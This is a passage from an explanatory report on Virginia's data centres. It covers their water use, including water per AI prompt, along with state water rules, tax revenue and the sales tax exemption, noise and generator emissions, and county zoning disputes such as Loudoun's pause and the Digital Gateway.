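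Just over a third of the industry's water in 2023 was reclaimed. Loudoun probably accounted for nearly all of this, since its system delivered a similar amount to data centres in 2024 (736 million gallons, according to Neenan and Casper). Loudoun Water reports that its deliveries of reclaimed water to all customers passed 750 million gallons in 2025. Few other places in Virginia can do the same soon. At the time of JLARC's report, DEQ allowed only two utilities to supply reclaimed water for evaporative cooling, and a small utility may not collect enough wastewater to make the pipes worth building.

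### The hottest days

The main difficulty for water utilities is peak demand, which yearly totals don't show. ICPRB estimates that data centres around Washington consume about 4 million gallons a day on average but 15 million on a peak day. The peak comes when people are also watering their gardens and the Potomac is at its lowest. The river provides 75 per cent of the supply for the region's three main utilities. In Prince William County, data centres account for 1.4 per cent of the water system's average demand but 6 per cent of its maximum demand.

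A utility must build its pipes and treatment plants for the busiest day, even if they are half idle for the rest of the year. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) reports that a large site with evaporative cooling can need more than 1 million gallons on a summer day, and that some planned sites could need 8 million, which would be 40 per cent of Trap Rock's capacity.

Storage helps because a utility can fill a reservoir in winter and draw it down in summer. Loudoun Water is turning an old quarry into a reservoir that will hold more than 1 billion gallons, according to its *Annual Comprehensive Financial Report* (2026). When full, it could keep Trap Rock running at its maximum for 50 days. Virginia's worst drought in 20 years made the need for such reserves clearer in 2026. By late May every locality was under a drought watch or warning, according to Virginia DEQ's *New Requirement for Reporting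 Data Center Water Use* (2026).

ICPRB projects that by 2050 data centres around Washington will consume 22 million gallons a day on average and more than 80 million at peak, over five times as much as now. This projection is much less certain than today's figures because it depends on PJM's demand forecasts and on how many new buildings are cooled by evaporating water, a number that liquid cooling could sharply reduce.

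### Water per prompt

Google's August 2025 study estimated that a median text prompt to Gemini uses 0.26 millilitres (ml) of water, about five drops. Sam Altman put the figure for an average ChatGPT query at about 0.32 ml. A 2023 study by Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, and his colleagues estimated 10 to 50 ml for a medium-length answer from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. In 2025 the French company Mistral reported 45 ml for a 400-token answer, using a broader life-cycle method.

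These figures depend on the electricity a prompt needs and on how much water goes with each unit of electricity:

water in ml = energy in Wh × litres of water per kWh.

Google's study used a figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, which implies about 1.1 litres of water per kWh. Ren's team assumed about 4 Wh per answer and included the water used at power plants, which Google left out. The table shows water use for both energy figures, with and without the water used at power plants, which is based on Berkeley Lab's figure of 4.5 litres per kWh.

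| Energy per prompt | On-site water only | Including power plants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | 1.3 ml |
| 4 Wh | 4.4 ml | 22 ml |

The highest result is about 85 times the lowest. Energy per prompt accounts for a factor of 17 and power plants for a factor of five. Location also matters. At the Potomac basin's average rate, a 0.24 Wh prompt would use only 0.03 ml of water on site.

Ren objected that Google had left out most of the water and then compared its result with older estimates that included power plants. He is right that the comparison was unfair, and an estimate of AI's total water use should include water used both on site and at power plants. But a county deciding whether to approve a data centre mainly needs the on-site figure, because its own utility has to supply that water.

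Short text prompts need little water, whichever method is used. A billion prompts a day at Google's figure would use 260,000 litres daily, slightly less than one 100 MW site at the Potomac average. Training uses more, but still a modest amount compared with a large site. Ren's team estimated that training GPT-3 might have evaporated more than 700,000 litres on site, according to Route Fifty's *The surging demand for data is guzzling Virginia’s water* (2024). A 100 MW site evaporating one litre per kWh would use that much in seven hours.

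### When the same volume does harm

Around Washington, 4 million gallons a day is a small part of the water a large river supplies. East of Interstate 95, much of Virginia depends on groundwater. Wells there have pumped so much water from the Potomac aquifer, mostly for paper mills, that water levels have fallen below sea level in places. The land there is sinking, and salt water could move into the aquifer.

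Virginia DEQ modelled a well field taking 3 million gallons a day at sites across this area to see how much water new industries such as data centres could draw. None would have qualified for a permit. The most any site could support was 360,000 gallons a day, in Northumberland County, far from where data centres are being built. In Henrico the limit was below 30,000 gallons a day. A 100 MW site at the Potomac average needs 80,000 gallons a day, so it could not rely on a new well in Henrico.

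DEQ's finding about the aquifer is a serious constraint for the many rural sites along the Interstate 95 corridor that have no large water system nearby. But DEQ studied only groundwater, and other sites can still buy river water or reclaimed water from a utility. Main (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding, in the commentary *DEQ study throws cold water on data center development east of I-95*, that the aquifer's condition "means no water-cooled data centers".

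A similar volume can be a problem in a dry region such as Santiago, Chile. The area had been in drought for a decade when Google planned a data centre there that could draw up to 169 litres a second (3.9 million gallons a day) from an aquifer with far less water to spare than the Potomac. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit because the review had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. The damage was only predicted, as the data centre never drew the water, and Google later said it would start again with air cooling.

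### Virginia's new rules

In 2024 JLARC found that local officials disagreed about whether they could ask a developer how much water a site would use, and it recommended that the legislature give them that power. The Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) partly does so. Before a county approves a rezoning or special permit for a site that needs 100 MW or more, it must require a noise study and may also require a study of the effects on groundwater and surface water. The law does not cover smaller sites, projects that need no such approval, or expansions of up to 100 MW at sites that already have approval.

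Since 1 July 2026, water providers have had to report the water they deliver to data centres separately from deliveries to other industry. The first reports are due in January 2027. They should fill many of the gaps in JLARC's figures, but they will cover data centres only once they are running. Main writes that the House bill originally required developers to disclose their water use when they applied for permits, but that the final version did not.

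The 2026 state budget sets cooling standards for two kinds of area. By 1 July 2027, DEQ must write criteria for identifying "Cooling Water Scarcity Areas", where evaporation could harm other users' supplies. Before July 2032, data centres in these areas must show that they have minimised their use of any type of water and adopted the best available water-saving technology. New data centres in the Eastern Virginia Groundwater Management Area, which covers most of the land east of Interstate 95, must meet the same test if they complete an air permit application after 1 January 2027. In both kinds of area, sites may use direct evaporative cooling only alongside a technology that DEQ has approved.

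The Virginia General Assembly's budget text sets no limit in gallons, so its effect depends largely on how strictly DEQ judges what a site could have saved. It also lists closed-loop systems as an acceptable technology without specifying how the loop must release its heat. According to News From The States, an earlier version would have required data centres in the groundwater area to use air cooling, a closed loop, or only recycled water or stormwater. State senator Glen Sturtevant complained that some parts of Virginia would get weaker protection than others, or none.

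Standards that vary by place are reasonable when water supplies differ so much. A single statewide ban on evaporative cooling would push sites beside the Potomac towards chillers, which would add to peak electricity demand and save water that is plentiful for most of the year. A more serious problem is that existing rules requiring large consumers to offset their water use when the river is low don't cover sites that buy from utilities, as data centres in the Potomac basin usually do. ICPRB recommends extending those protections to large sites that utilities supply.

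In September 2026 Governor Abigail Spanberger proposed further requirements on data centres' use of public water, according to the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *Governor Spanberger Unveils Strong New Data Center Requirements* (2026). Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality must also report by 31 December on groundwater in Fauquier County and western Loudoun, where many homes have their own wells. The report must advise whether the area needs permit rules like those in eastern Virginia.

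## What do Virginia and its counties gain from data centres, and what does it cost them?

Virginia's counties gain far more tax from data centres than the state does. Loudoun expects $1.3 billion from them this year. The state waives sales tax on most of what data centres buy, and JLARC estimates that it gets back 22 cents in other taxes for each dollar waived. Whether the state loses money depends on how many data centres would have come without the waiver, and estimates of that vary widely. Construction supports tens of thousands of jobs, but finished buildings employ few people. Some neighbours also live with constant noise or exhaust fumes.

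### What a county collects

Virginia counties tax land, buildings and business equipment every year. In a data centre, the equipment is usually worth more than the building. Companies using the state's sales tax exemption for data centres reported investing $48.6 billion in the fiscal year ending June 2025, including $33.2 billion in exempt equipment and software (Virginia Department of Taxation, *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report*, 2026).

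*Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) gives the figure of $1.3 billion for Loudoun, or roughly $3,000 per resident. Data centres need few public services in return. A typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors, so it brings few families who need school places.

In 2024 JLARC compared five localities with established data centre markets. The industry provided between less than 1 per cent and 31 per cent of their local revenue, with Loudoun at the top. If Loudoun lost that money and kept its spending the same, everyone else would have to pay

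0.31 ÷ 0.69 = 45 per cent more

in local taxes and charges. This overstates what data centres save a household, because the county might have spent less if it had never had the money, and other businesses would have used some of the land. Even so, Loudoun can tax homes at a much lower rate than it could without data centres and still provide the same services. Poorer places can benefit too. Microsoft's site in rural Mecklenburg County, on the North Carolina border, provides about a quarter of the county's budget, according to Cardinal News (2026).

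Relying on this revenue is risky because computers lose value quickly. Suppose a county taxes equipment at 4 per cent of its assessed value, and assesses a server at 50 per cent of its price in the first year, 40 per cent in the second and so on down to 10 per cent. Servers costing $1 billion would then bring in $60 million over five years, or $12 million a year. If the owner kept them for seven years instead of five, with the assessment staying at 10 per cent, the county would collect $68 million, or $9.7 million a year. Annual revenue would fall by 19 per cent even if every data centre stayed open. The Virginia Department of Taxation notes that more companies are keeping their equipment for longer.

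Counties also compete with one another for data centres. Some have greatly reduced their tax rates on computers, which lowers the revenue they collect from any data centres that come.

### The state's sales tax exemption

Virginia lets qualifying data centres and their tenants buy servers, network equipment, chillers and backup generators without paying sales tax. The exemption also covers replacements, but not general building work. To qualify, an operator signs an agreement with the state's economic development agency, VEDP, normally to invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs. The exemption runs until 2035. Under a 2023 law, companies that invest at least $35 billion can keep it until 2040, and those that invest $100 billion until 2050.

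Virginia has had some version of its data centre tax exemption since 2008, and JLARC dates the current one from 2010. *Virginia’s Data Center Tax Debate* (2026), an article by The Commonwealth Institute, a group that campaigns for higher public spending, reports that officials first expected the exemption to reduce revenue by only about $2.1 million a year. When the legislature renewed it in 2016, the estimated revenue loss for fiscal 2021 was $56.6 million.

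| Fiscal year | All sales tax waived, as companies reported it | State's share, as JLARC counts it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $673.5 million | – |
| 2023 | $928.6 million | $685 million |
| 2024 | $1,292.5 million | $1.0 billion |
| 2025 | $1,941.4 million | about $1.3 billion |

The columns differ because JLARC leaves out local and regional sales tax. Sales tax in Northern Virginia totals 6 per cent of the price, including the state's 4.3 per cent. JLARC's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *JLARC: Data centers received $2.7B in state tax cuts* (JoJack, 2025). The 2025 figure is JLARC's five-year total minus its four-year total.

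Early in 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gave a third figure, $1.6 billion, as the value for the most recent fiscal year. This is probably the average of 2024 and 2025, $1.617 billion.

Older estimates are much too low. Until 2022 the state collected figures only from companies still working towards their investment targets, so it knew little about what companies bought after meeting them. Better reporting raised the estimates from $80–100 million a year to $412–685 million, according to JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2024*. Companies still supply the figures, and the state does not check them.

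The exemption is now by far Virginia's largest business incentive. It accounts for 60 per cent of the $6.8 billion in incentives that JLARC counted over ten years, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026), even though that total includes only five years of the exemption. In 2025, 62 companies qualified for the exemption and 56 claimed it. JLARC found that five companies had received 82 per cent of the benefit in 2023.

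### Jobs and the state's economy

JLARC estimated in 2024 that data centres contribute 74,000 jobs, $5.5 billion in pay and $9.1 billion in GDP to Virginia's economy each year. About 59,000 of those jobs come from construction. Of the other 15,000 or so, only about 4,400 are in the data centres themselves. The rest are at suppliers and in businesses where the workers spend their pay.

The construction jobs last only as long as companies keep building. An electrician who finishes one data centre needs another one to work on, so a fall in new projects would quickly reduce the total number of jobs, even if every existing data centre stayed open.

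The estimate uses data from fiscal 2021 to 2023, before the largest increases in investment, so it is probably too low for 2026. But it measures the activity that the industry supports, some of which Virginia would have had without data centres. Some of the electricians would have worked on factories or hospitals instead, and other businesses would have used some of the land. The estimate also does not subtract harms to other people, such as higher electricity bills or noise.

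Companies that use the exemption reported 9,395 jobs in fiscal 2025, more than twice JLARC's figure for direct employment, though the two figures cover different years and probably different groups of workers. Dividing the $1.94 billion of waived tax by these jobs gives about $207,000 per job for the year. The result is similar in three urban counties in Washington State, where data centres saved $42.4 million in tax from 2023 to 2026 and reported adding 53 permanent jobs, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). That is $200,000 per job a year. The exemption is therefore a very expensive way to create permanent jobs, and the case for it depends on construction and local tax revenue.

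### What the state gets back

In November 2026 JLARC staff presented a new estimate for fiscal 2021 to 2025. The exemption saved data centres an average of $811.5 million a year in state sales tax, and the activity it attracted produced $179.4 million a year in other state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar of sales tax forgone.

The same review found large benefits for the wider economy. Each $1 million of waived tax generated 29 jobs and $6 million of economic activity (Scott, 2026, *JLARC: Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years*). An earlier JLARC comparison had ranked the exemption second among Virginia's incentives (Cardinal News, 2026, *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd-best*). That ranking, which supporters quote, is compatible with the 22 cents that opponents quote. If a dollar of waived tax produces $6 of activity, the state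 would need to collect about 17 cents in tax on each dollar of that activity to recover the full dollar, but it collects less than 4 cents.

JLARC's figure of 22 cents leaves out the money that counties receive. The Department of Taxation's report, for which VEDP did the modelling, includes that money and is more favourable. It estimates that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will produce $1.72 billion in state taxes and $3.63 billion in local taxes over five years. The total, $5.35 billion, is 1.7 times the $3.23 billion in sales tax waived.

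That ratio is probably too high. The model counts existing jobs as saved by the exemption, on the assumption that a data centre might close if its owner stopped replacing equipment. It also runs a separate five-year calculation for each year's investments and adds the results, so it appears to count taxes from many of the same jobs twice.

Opponents of the sales tax exemption told Sowers that it costs much more than data centres generate in property taxes. This is doubtful for Virginia as a whole. Loudoun's $1.3 billion in property tax alone equals two-thirds of all the sales tax waived in 2025, and the county has only about half of the state's industry. The complaint is fairer for a taxpayer in a county without data centres, who shares the cost of the waiver and gets none of the property tax.

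### Does the exemption attract data centres?

Virginia loses revenue by waiving tax on a company's equipment only if the company would have bought it in Virginia anyway. If the company would otherwise have gone to Ohio, Virginia loses nothing and collects whatever other taxes the data centre pays.

The Department of Taxation's figures show how much depends on this. With the exemption, the state and its localities collect an estimated $5.35 billion in other taxes. Without it, they would collect both those taxes and the $3.23 billion of sales tax, but only from the data centres that still came:

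taxes without the exemption = share that would have come anyway × $8.58 billion.

| Share that would have come anyway | Taxes without the exemption | Taxes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.86 billion | $5.35 billion |
| 62% (break-even) | $5.35 billion | $5.35 billion |
| 70% | $6.01 billion | $5.35 billion |

The 10 per cent figure is JLARC's 2019 estimate, which the department still uses. The 70 per cent figure comes from a state review in Georgia, which has had a similar exemption since 2018. University of Georgia researchers concluded that this share of data centre construction there would have happened without the tax breaks, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

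The state's own budget breaks even at a much lower share, when 22 per cent of the data centres would have come without the exemption. On JLARC's November figures, the state gains $179.4 million a year from the data centres that the exemption attracts and loses sales tax only on those that would have come anyway ($179.4 million ÷ $811.5 million = 22 per cent). The state comes out about $98 million a year ahead if that share is 10 per cent, and loses about $390 million a year if it is 70 per cent.

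Companies have unanimously told JLARC that ending the exemption would make Virginia less attractive. They have an interest in keeping it, but their claim is plausible for some projects. At least 38 states offer tax incentives for data centres, so a company choosing between two otherwise similar sites could save money by building where the tax doesn't apply, and would save again each time it replaced its servers.

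However, the tax waived in fiscal 2025 was only 4 per cent of what the companies invested that year. Cloud companies that must build near their existing sites would probably pay 4 per cent more rather than move. The long wait for grid connections also suggests that more companies want to build in Virginia than the state can supply with power. Richard Stuart, a Republican state senator, said repealing the exemption would not slow construction "one iota", according to PBS's *Virginia has a data center boon*.

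JLARC's estimate that 10 per cent of the investment would have come without the exemption now looks too low for Northern Virginia, since it predates both the AI boom and the worst of the power shortage. The estimate is especially doubtful for replacement servers, because a company with a working building in Ashburn has a strong reason to refill it. The exemption probably matters more for AI training campuses, which can go almost anywhere, and for rural counties. Cardinal News credits an early tax bill with bringing Microsoft to Mecklenburg two years later, though the timing alone does not prove it. An exemption limited to such places would cost much less.

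Some supporters of the exemption think this calculation is irrelevant. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* argues that a server is production equipment, like a metalworking machine, and that states should not charge sales tax on either. Forty-six states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. The principle is reasonable, because taxing a business's equipment and then its products taxes the same goods twice. But it would justify exempting every data centre, however small, whereas Virginia exempts only those that meet its investment and job targets.

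### The 2026 budget compromise

A dispute over the exemption held up Virginia's budget for months. The Senate voted to end it from 2027, with 21 Democrats and seven Republicans in favour. Ending it would have raised an estimated $1.9 billion for state and local governments over two years. The House of Delegates wanted to keep the exemption and require data centres to meet stricter clean energy standards. In mid-June the Senate offered to keep it if data centres paid a fee on their diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).

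Repeal also carried a legal risk. JLARC had warned that denying Amazon its promised extension could lead to a lawsuit, because the company had negotiated its investment agreement on the assumption that it would get one. A legislator quoted in SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers* replied that the agreements allow for changes in state policy.

The final budget left the exemption alone and taxed data centres' electricity instead, at $0.011 per kWh in fiscal 2027 and 2028. Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, describes it as the first statewide tax of its kind in the United States. A site that draws a steady 100 MW owes

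876 million kWh × $0.011 = $9.6 million a year.

The tax reaches its $600 million cap when data centres use 54.5 TWh a year. The state must return any revenue above the cap to qualifying data centres, so further growth brings the state no more money from this tax. If data centres used 80 TWh a year, they would pay an average of only 0.75 cents per kWh after refunds.

Even the full $600 million is less than a third of the sales tax waived in fiscal 2025. The sales tax exemption and the electricity tax also affect companies differently. Suppose there are two 100 MW sites, and every five years one buys $1 billion of ordinary servers and the other buys $3 billion of AI servers. The exemption saves the first $12 million a year and the second $36 million, but both owe $9.6 million a year in electricity tax. The compromise therefore recovers most of the benefit from the ordinary site and about a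 quarter from the AI site.

The legislature also told its Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy to study the exemption and recommend ways for the state to raise revenue directly from data centres. The subcommittee must also study the industry's effects on the environment and quality of life, according to the Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*. The subcommittee's recommendations are due by 15 December 2026, and it had published none by early December.

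Its members were still divided in the autumn. At a tense meeting on 26 October, Delegate Vivian Watts said the state had "leverage we never had before" (Kutner, 2026, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting*). The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had responded to the first meeting in August by comparing the exemption with the one for manufacturers (WTVR, 2026). Virginia's choice may become easier if rival states act first. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas has proposed ending his state's exemption (The Commonwealth Institute).

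### Noise

Data centres' cooling equipment runs day and night, and much of its noise is a low hum. JLARC found this is too quiet to damage hearing and rarely breaks local noise limits, but some people living nearby say it never stops and affects their well-being. Their accounts are evidence of a nuisance, though not of any particular illness. A large majority of data centres cause no noise complaints because of their location or design.

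A hum can disturb people without breaking the rules partly because of how inspectors measure sound. The usual decibel scale gives less weight to low frequencies, which ears detect less well. At 63 Hz it subtracts about 26 decibels, so a hum of 75 decibels registers as 49 and would be within a limit of 55. Low-frequency sound also passes through walls more easily than high-frequency sound.

Local noise ordinances mostly target short, loud disturbances such as parties and barking dogs, and the maximum civil penalty of $500 does not deter the owner of a building worth hundreds of millions of dollars. JLARC recommended putting noise limits in zoning rules instead, where counties could set maximum levels for low-frequency sound, specify how to measure it and impose stronger penalties. Some counties were unsure whether they had the power to do this, or to require a developer to model the noise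 before building.

Virginia has since dealt with part of the problem. Counties must now require noise studies for large sites that need a rezoning or special permit, and the 2026 budget includes a framework for enforceable noise standards. A study before construction is more useful than a fine afterwards, because moving cooling equipment or adding barriers costs much less at the design stage than after the building is finished.

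### Generators and turbines

Data centres' diesel backup generators emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, as well as carbon monoxide and fine particles. Permits from Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) limit when and how long the generators may run, and how much each site may emit in a year.

In 2024 JLARC found that data centre generators produced less than 4 per cent of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxides and at most 0.1 per cent of its carbon monoxide and particles. The shares are small because the generators rarely run except for maintenance tests. But pollution can still be high near a large group of data centres, and DEQ was still studying local air quality when JLARC reported.

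The generators may also run more often in future, and many may run at once, as they did in the grid disturbance of July 2026. If regulators cut off data centres from the grid during power shortages, the generators would often run on hot days, when smog is already bad.

Gas turbines that supply a site permanently can emit far more over a year than backup diesel generators, even if their exhaust is much cleaner, because they run for much longer. A generator tested for an hour each month runs for 12 hours a year, while a turbine that never stops runs for 8,760. JLARC's reassuring figures are for backup generators, so they are of little use in judging the air near a site such as Vantage's in Sterling, which makes its own power.

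### Homes and land

One-third of Virginia's data centres are near residential areas, according to JLARC. Some counties did not classify data centres as industrial buildings, and others had zoned industrial land right beside homes. JLARC expects industry trends to cause more conflicts.

Data centre developers can pay more for land than most other buyers. Owners who sell get higher prices, and the county collects more property tax, but home builders, shop owners and other smaller businesses have to compete for the remaining land. In Loudoun, where large sites have almost run out, this competition probably raises the cost of new housing.

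The effect on the price of existing homes is much less certain. Noise, power lines and the sight of a very large building should make a nearby house less attractive, while Loudoun's lower tax rate makes houses throughout the county more attractive. Developers may also pay a high price for a house on land they want. Comparing average prices in counties with and without data centres would mix these effects, and Northern Virginia's high incomes would distort the comparison further. A better test would follow sales of similar houses at different distances from the same data centre, before and after it opened. Since most data centres cause no noise complaints, any large losses are likely to fall on a fairly small number of homes close to the noisiest sites.

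## How does a Virginia county decide where a data centre may be built?

A Virginia county uses zoning, the rules on what owners may build on each piece of land, to decide where data centres may be built. For 25 years, Loudoun County's rules let companies build data centres without a vote by elected officials. The county ended that in March 2025, and Prince William County ended automatic approvals in September 2026. In November 2026 Loudoun also paused new applications, although its attorney had warned that Virginia law seldom allows this. A county board can refuse a building or a substation, but it does not control the high-voltage lines or when the electricity arrives.

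### The zoning tools

Every county has a comprehensive plan, a long-range policy with maps of the development the county wants in each area. The plan guides officials, but the zoning ordinance is the law that permits or forbids a building. The ordinance's map divides the county into districts, and its text lists the uses allowed in each district and sets standards such as maximum heights.

Where data centres are a by-right use, the developer submits a site plan showing the buildings, roads and drainage, and county staff must approve it if it meets the standards. Neighbours can complain, but no elected official votes on it. Where data centres need a special exception, approval takes much longer. According to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*, a law firm's guide, staff review the proposal, and the planning commission and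 the elected Board of Supervisors each hold a public hearing. The board may refuse the proposal or approve it with conditions on matters such as noise. Prince William County calls this type of approval a special use permit.

If a district does not allow data centres at all, the developer must ask the board to rezone the land. Developers usually offer written promises, called proffers, such as a height limit or a belt of trees. Once the board accepts them, they bind later owners too.

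| Position of the land | What the developer needs | Who makes the main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres are a by-right use | Site plan | County staff |
| Data centres need a special exception | Special exception, then site plan | Elected board |
| The district does not allow data centres | Rezoning, usually with proffers, then site plan | Elected board |
| The comprehensive plan also reserves the land for something else | Usually a plan amendment as well as the rezoning | Elected board |

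An overlay district adds rules on top of the ordinary zoning map. A county can use one to encourage building or to restrict it, for example around an airport. Prince William County created an overlay in 2016 to steer data centres towards chosen areas.

These tools depend on one another. Loudoun, for example, had to amend both its comprehensive plan and its ordinance to end by-right approval (Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy, 2026).

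### Dillon's Rule and why moratoria are risky

Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which a county has only the powers that the state legislature expressly grants, those that a granted power clearly implies, and those it cannot function without. If it is unclear whether a county has a power, courts rule that it does not. Some counties were therefore unsure whether they could ask a developer for a noise study until the legislature settled the matter. Maryland's counties have broader powers, and several have paused data centre applications this year.

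The General Assembly has given counties the power to plan and zone, but no general power to stop processing applications. Fairfax County tried to freeze site plans in the 1970s while it revised its zoning, and the Supreme Court of Virginia struck down the freeze in 1975. In a past notice to residents, Loudoun County said its board "does not have the legal authority to implement a moratorium" on data centre applications, because it must consider each rezoning or special exception on its merits.

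In July 2026 Loudoun's county attorney, Leo Rogers, told the board that moratoria are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances. *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*, a summary by the law firm Venable, reports that his example of an exception was Virginia Beach, which delayed building permits during a water crisis. Loudoun could make only a weak argument that its overloaded grid is a similar emergency, because Dominion, not the county, supplies the electricity and can already make new customers wait when its lines are full.

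Some localities have adopted moratoriums anyway. Fluvanna County approved one in September 2025, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026), and Front Royal and Warren County followed in June 2026. A moratorium stays in force until someone successfully challenges it in court, and a developer who will later need the board's vote has good reason to wait rather than sue.

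Changing the ordinance, as Prince William did, is safer. State law clearly allows a board to do this when "public necessity, convenience, general welfare, and good zoning practice" require it, in the words of a Prince William County draft resolution (2026).

Even a lawful zoning change cannot stop a project if the landowner has a vested right to it. A landowner gains this right if the county has approved a specific project and the owner has relied on the approval in good faith and spent substantial money on the project. A company that has only bought land or filed an application usually has no vested right, so counties often choose to protect pending applications, which is known as grandfathering.

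### Loudoun ends by-right approval

Loudoun County began allowing data centres by right in 2000, when its zoning administrator classified them as office parks, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council. By mid-2026 the county had more than 250 data centres with 53 million square feet of space, more than twice the space it had in 2021.

On 18 March 2025 the board voted 7–2 to require a special exception in districts where data centres had been allowed by right. Schneider and Stolley (2025), two land-use lawyers, call the new review "stringent". But the board also voted 5–4 to exempt many earlier applications.

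Hemstreet's *Action Report of the March 18, 2025, Board of Supervisors Business Meeting* (2025), the county's record of the meeting, shows that four of the seven supervisors who voted to end by-right approval opposed the exemption, while the two who wanted to keep by-right approval supported it. Only the chair, Phyllis Randall, and supervisors Matthew Letourneau and Koran Saines voted for both measures. The exemption was therefore a compromise that most of the board thought either too generous or not generous enough, and it came under attack again the following year.

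Only developers who had applied before 12 February 2025 could qualify for the exemption. Projects that needed only staff approval also had to be at least 500 feet from homes, though developers could revise their plans to meet this standard. Two supervisors wanted to move the cut-off to 18 March, the day of the vote, but the other seven refused. The later date would have rewarded developers who had rushed in applications during the previous five weeks. Because the exemption is complicated, Loudoun County publishes a guide to help applicants work out whether they need a special exception.

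The March vote gave supervisors a say over new data centres but few detailed standards for judging them. On 16 September 2025, the board launched a second phase of rule-making to set these standards. It covers location, substations, on-site power plants, batteries, noise, building height and parking. Staff hoped for a final vote in December 2026, but the project manager warned that extra meetings could push it into 2027, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan*. The county now expects to finish in spring 2027.

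### The 23 exempt projects

The exemption covered 23 planned but unbuilt data centres. In 2026 supervisors Juli Briskman and Laura TeKrony, who had opposed the exemption, proposed requiring the new hearings and a final board vote for these projects, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

On 1 September the board postponed its decision to 6 October and asked the county attorney for advice, because members feared lawsuits. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* quoted Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, who warned that the proposal could damage Loudoun's business reputation "because you are just creating uncertainty". Neighbours wanted tighter limits, and one said she and her husband had thought about moving away.

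The legal risk differs from project to project. A developer with an approved site plan and heavy spending probably has a vested right that the board cannot remove. A developer with only a pending application relies on the 2025 exemption, which the board adopted and could repeal. Repeal would still be hard on a company that had bought land and designed a building because the county had promised less than 18 months earlier to apply the old rules. The best argument for repeal is that an exempt data centre makes as much noise and needs as much power as one under the new rules, so people living beside it deserve the same hearing.

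### The pause of November 2026

Briskman also proposed a broader pause covering data centre applications, site plans and substations while the county finished its new standards. On 22 July 2026 the board voted 6–1 to have staff prepare it. Briskman said Loudoun had become the world's data centre capital largely because it built "with little oversight". According to News From The States' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026), officials felt strong pressure from residents, who one supervisor said were "basically begging" them to act.

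On 15 September the board advanced a 12-month pause, as Yurrita reported in *Loudoun County supervisors advance 12-month data center moratorium* (2026). It approved a pause on 17 November by 7–1, with one further member not voting either way, but published reports disagree about its length:

| Report | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yurrita, *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (2026) | 10 months | Data centre applications |
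| Cornfield, *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects* (2026) | 12 months | Approvals for data centres and substations |
| Voltgrid News, *Loudoun County Sued for $334M Over Data Center, Substation Denials* (2026) | Up to 12 months | Data centres |

One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that a year counted from the September vote would end about ten months after the November vote. For anyone planning a project, the end date in the county's adopted resolution is more reliable than a headline.

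The legal basis for a pause is also unsettled. Virginia's code gives a board up to 12 months to decide a rezoning application, so Loudoun might defend a short pause as a delay within that limit. That would be a much narrower claim than a power to refuse all applications, and it would not justify delaying site plans, which have shorter deadlines. Rogers warned in July that a pause probably could not apply to projects that staff approve without a board vote.

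If he is right, the pause changes less than it appears to. The board could already refuse any new data centre that needed a special exception, so the pause mainly means it won't have to judge proposals before its new standards are ready. Exempt projects that need only a site plan could continue. The halt on substations may have more effect, because even a finished data centre cannot draw power from the grid without one.

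### The Digital Gateway

A rezoning can fail even after the board has approved it, as happened with Prince William's largest proposal, the Digital Gateway. Two developers, QTS and Compass, planned about 22 million square feet of data centres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two Civil War battles. That is equal to about two-fifths of all the data centre space Loudoun had in 2026.

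The land was mostly farms and houses on large plots, so the developers needed changes to both the comprehensive plan and the zoning map. Many owners wanted to sell. Opponents objected to the power lines, the effects on nearby homes and the industrial buildings next to the park.

The timing of the decision was also disputed. In June 2023 the board's chair, Ann Wheeler, who supported the project, lost her party's primary to Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed it. The next month the board considered suspending most land-use decisions from the November election until the new board took office in January. It rejected the idea 5–3, with every Democrat against and every Republican in favour (Massimo, 2023, *Prince William County Board Defeats Measure to Pause Land-Use Projects*). The outgoing board approved the rezonings in December 2023, a few weeks before its term ended.

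Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezonings because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearing. State law specifies when and how a county must advertise such hearings, so people have time to read the plans and prepare objections. The judge did not have to decide whether data centres belonged beside a battlefield. The developers abandoned the project in July 2026, more than two and a half years after the board approved it.

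Undoing a project of this size over a mistake in advertising the hearings is defensible, because hearings are the main protection residents have when a board changes the use of their neighbours' land. The county could easily have avoided the problem by waiting and advertising again, though that would have left the decision to the new board. As a result, the developers lost years of work, landowners lost their sales, and residents had to pay for a lawsuit to get a procedure that the law already guaranteed.

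### Prince William ends automatic approvals

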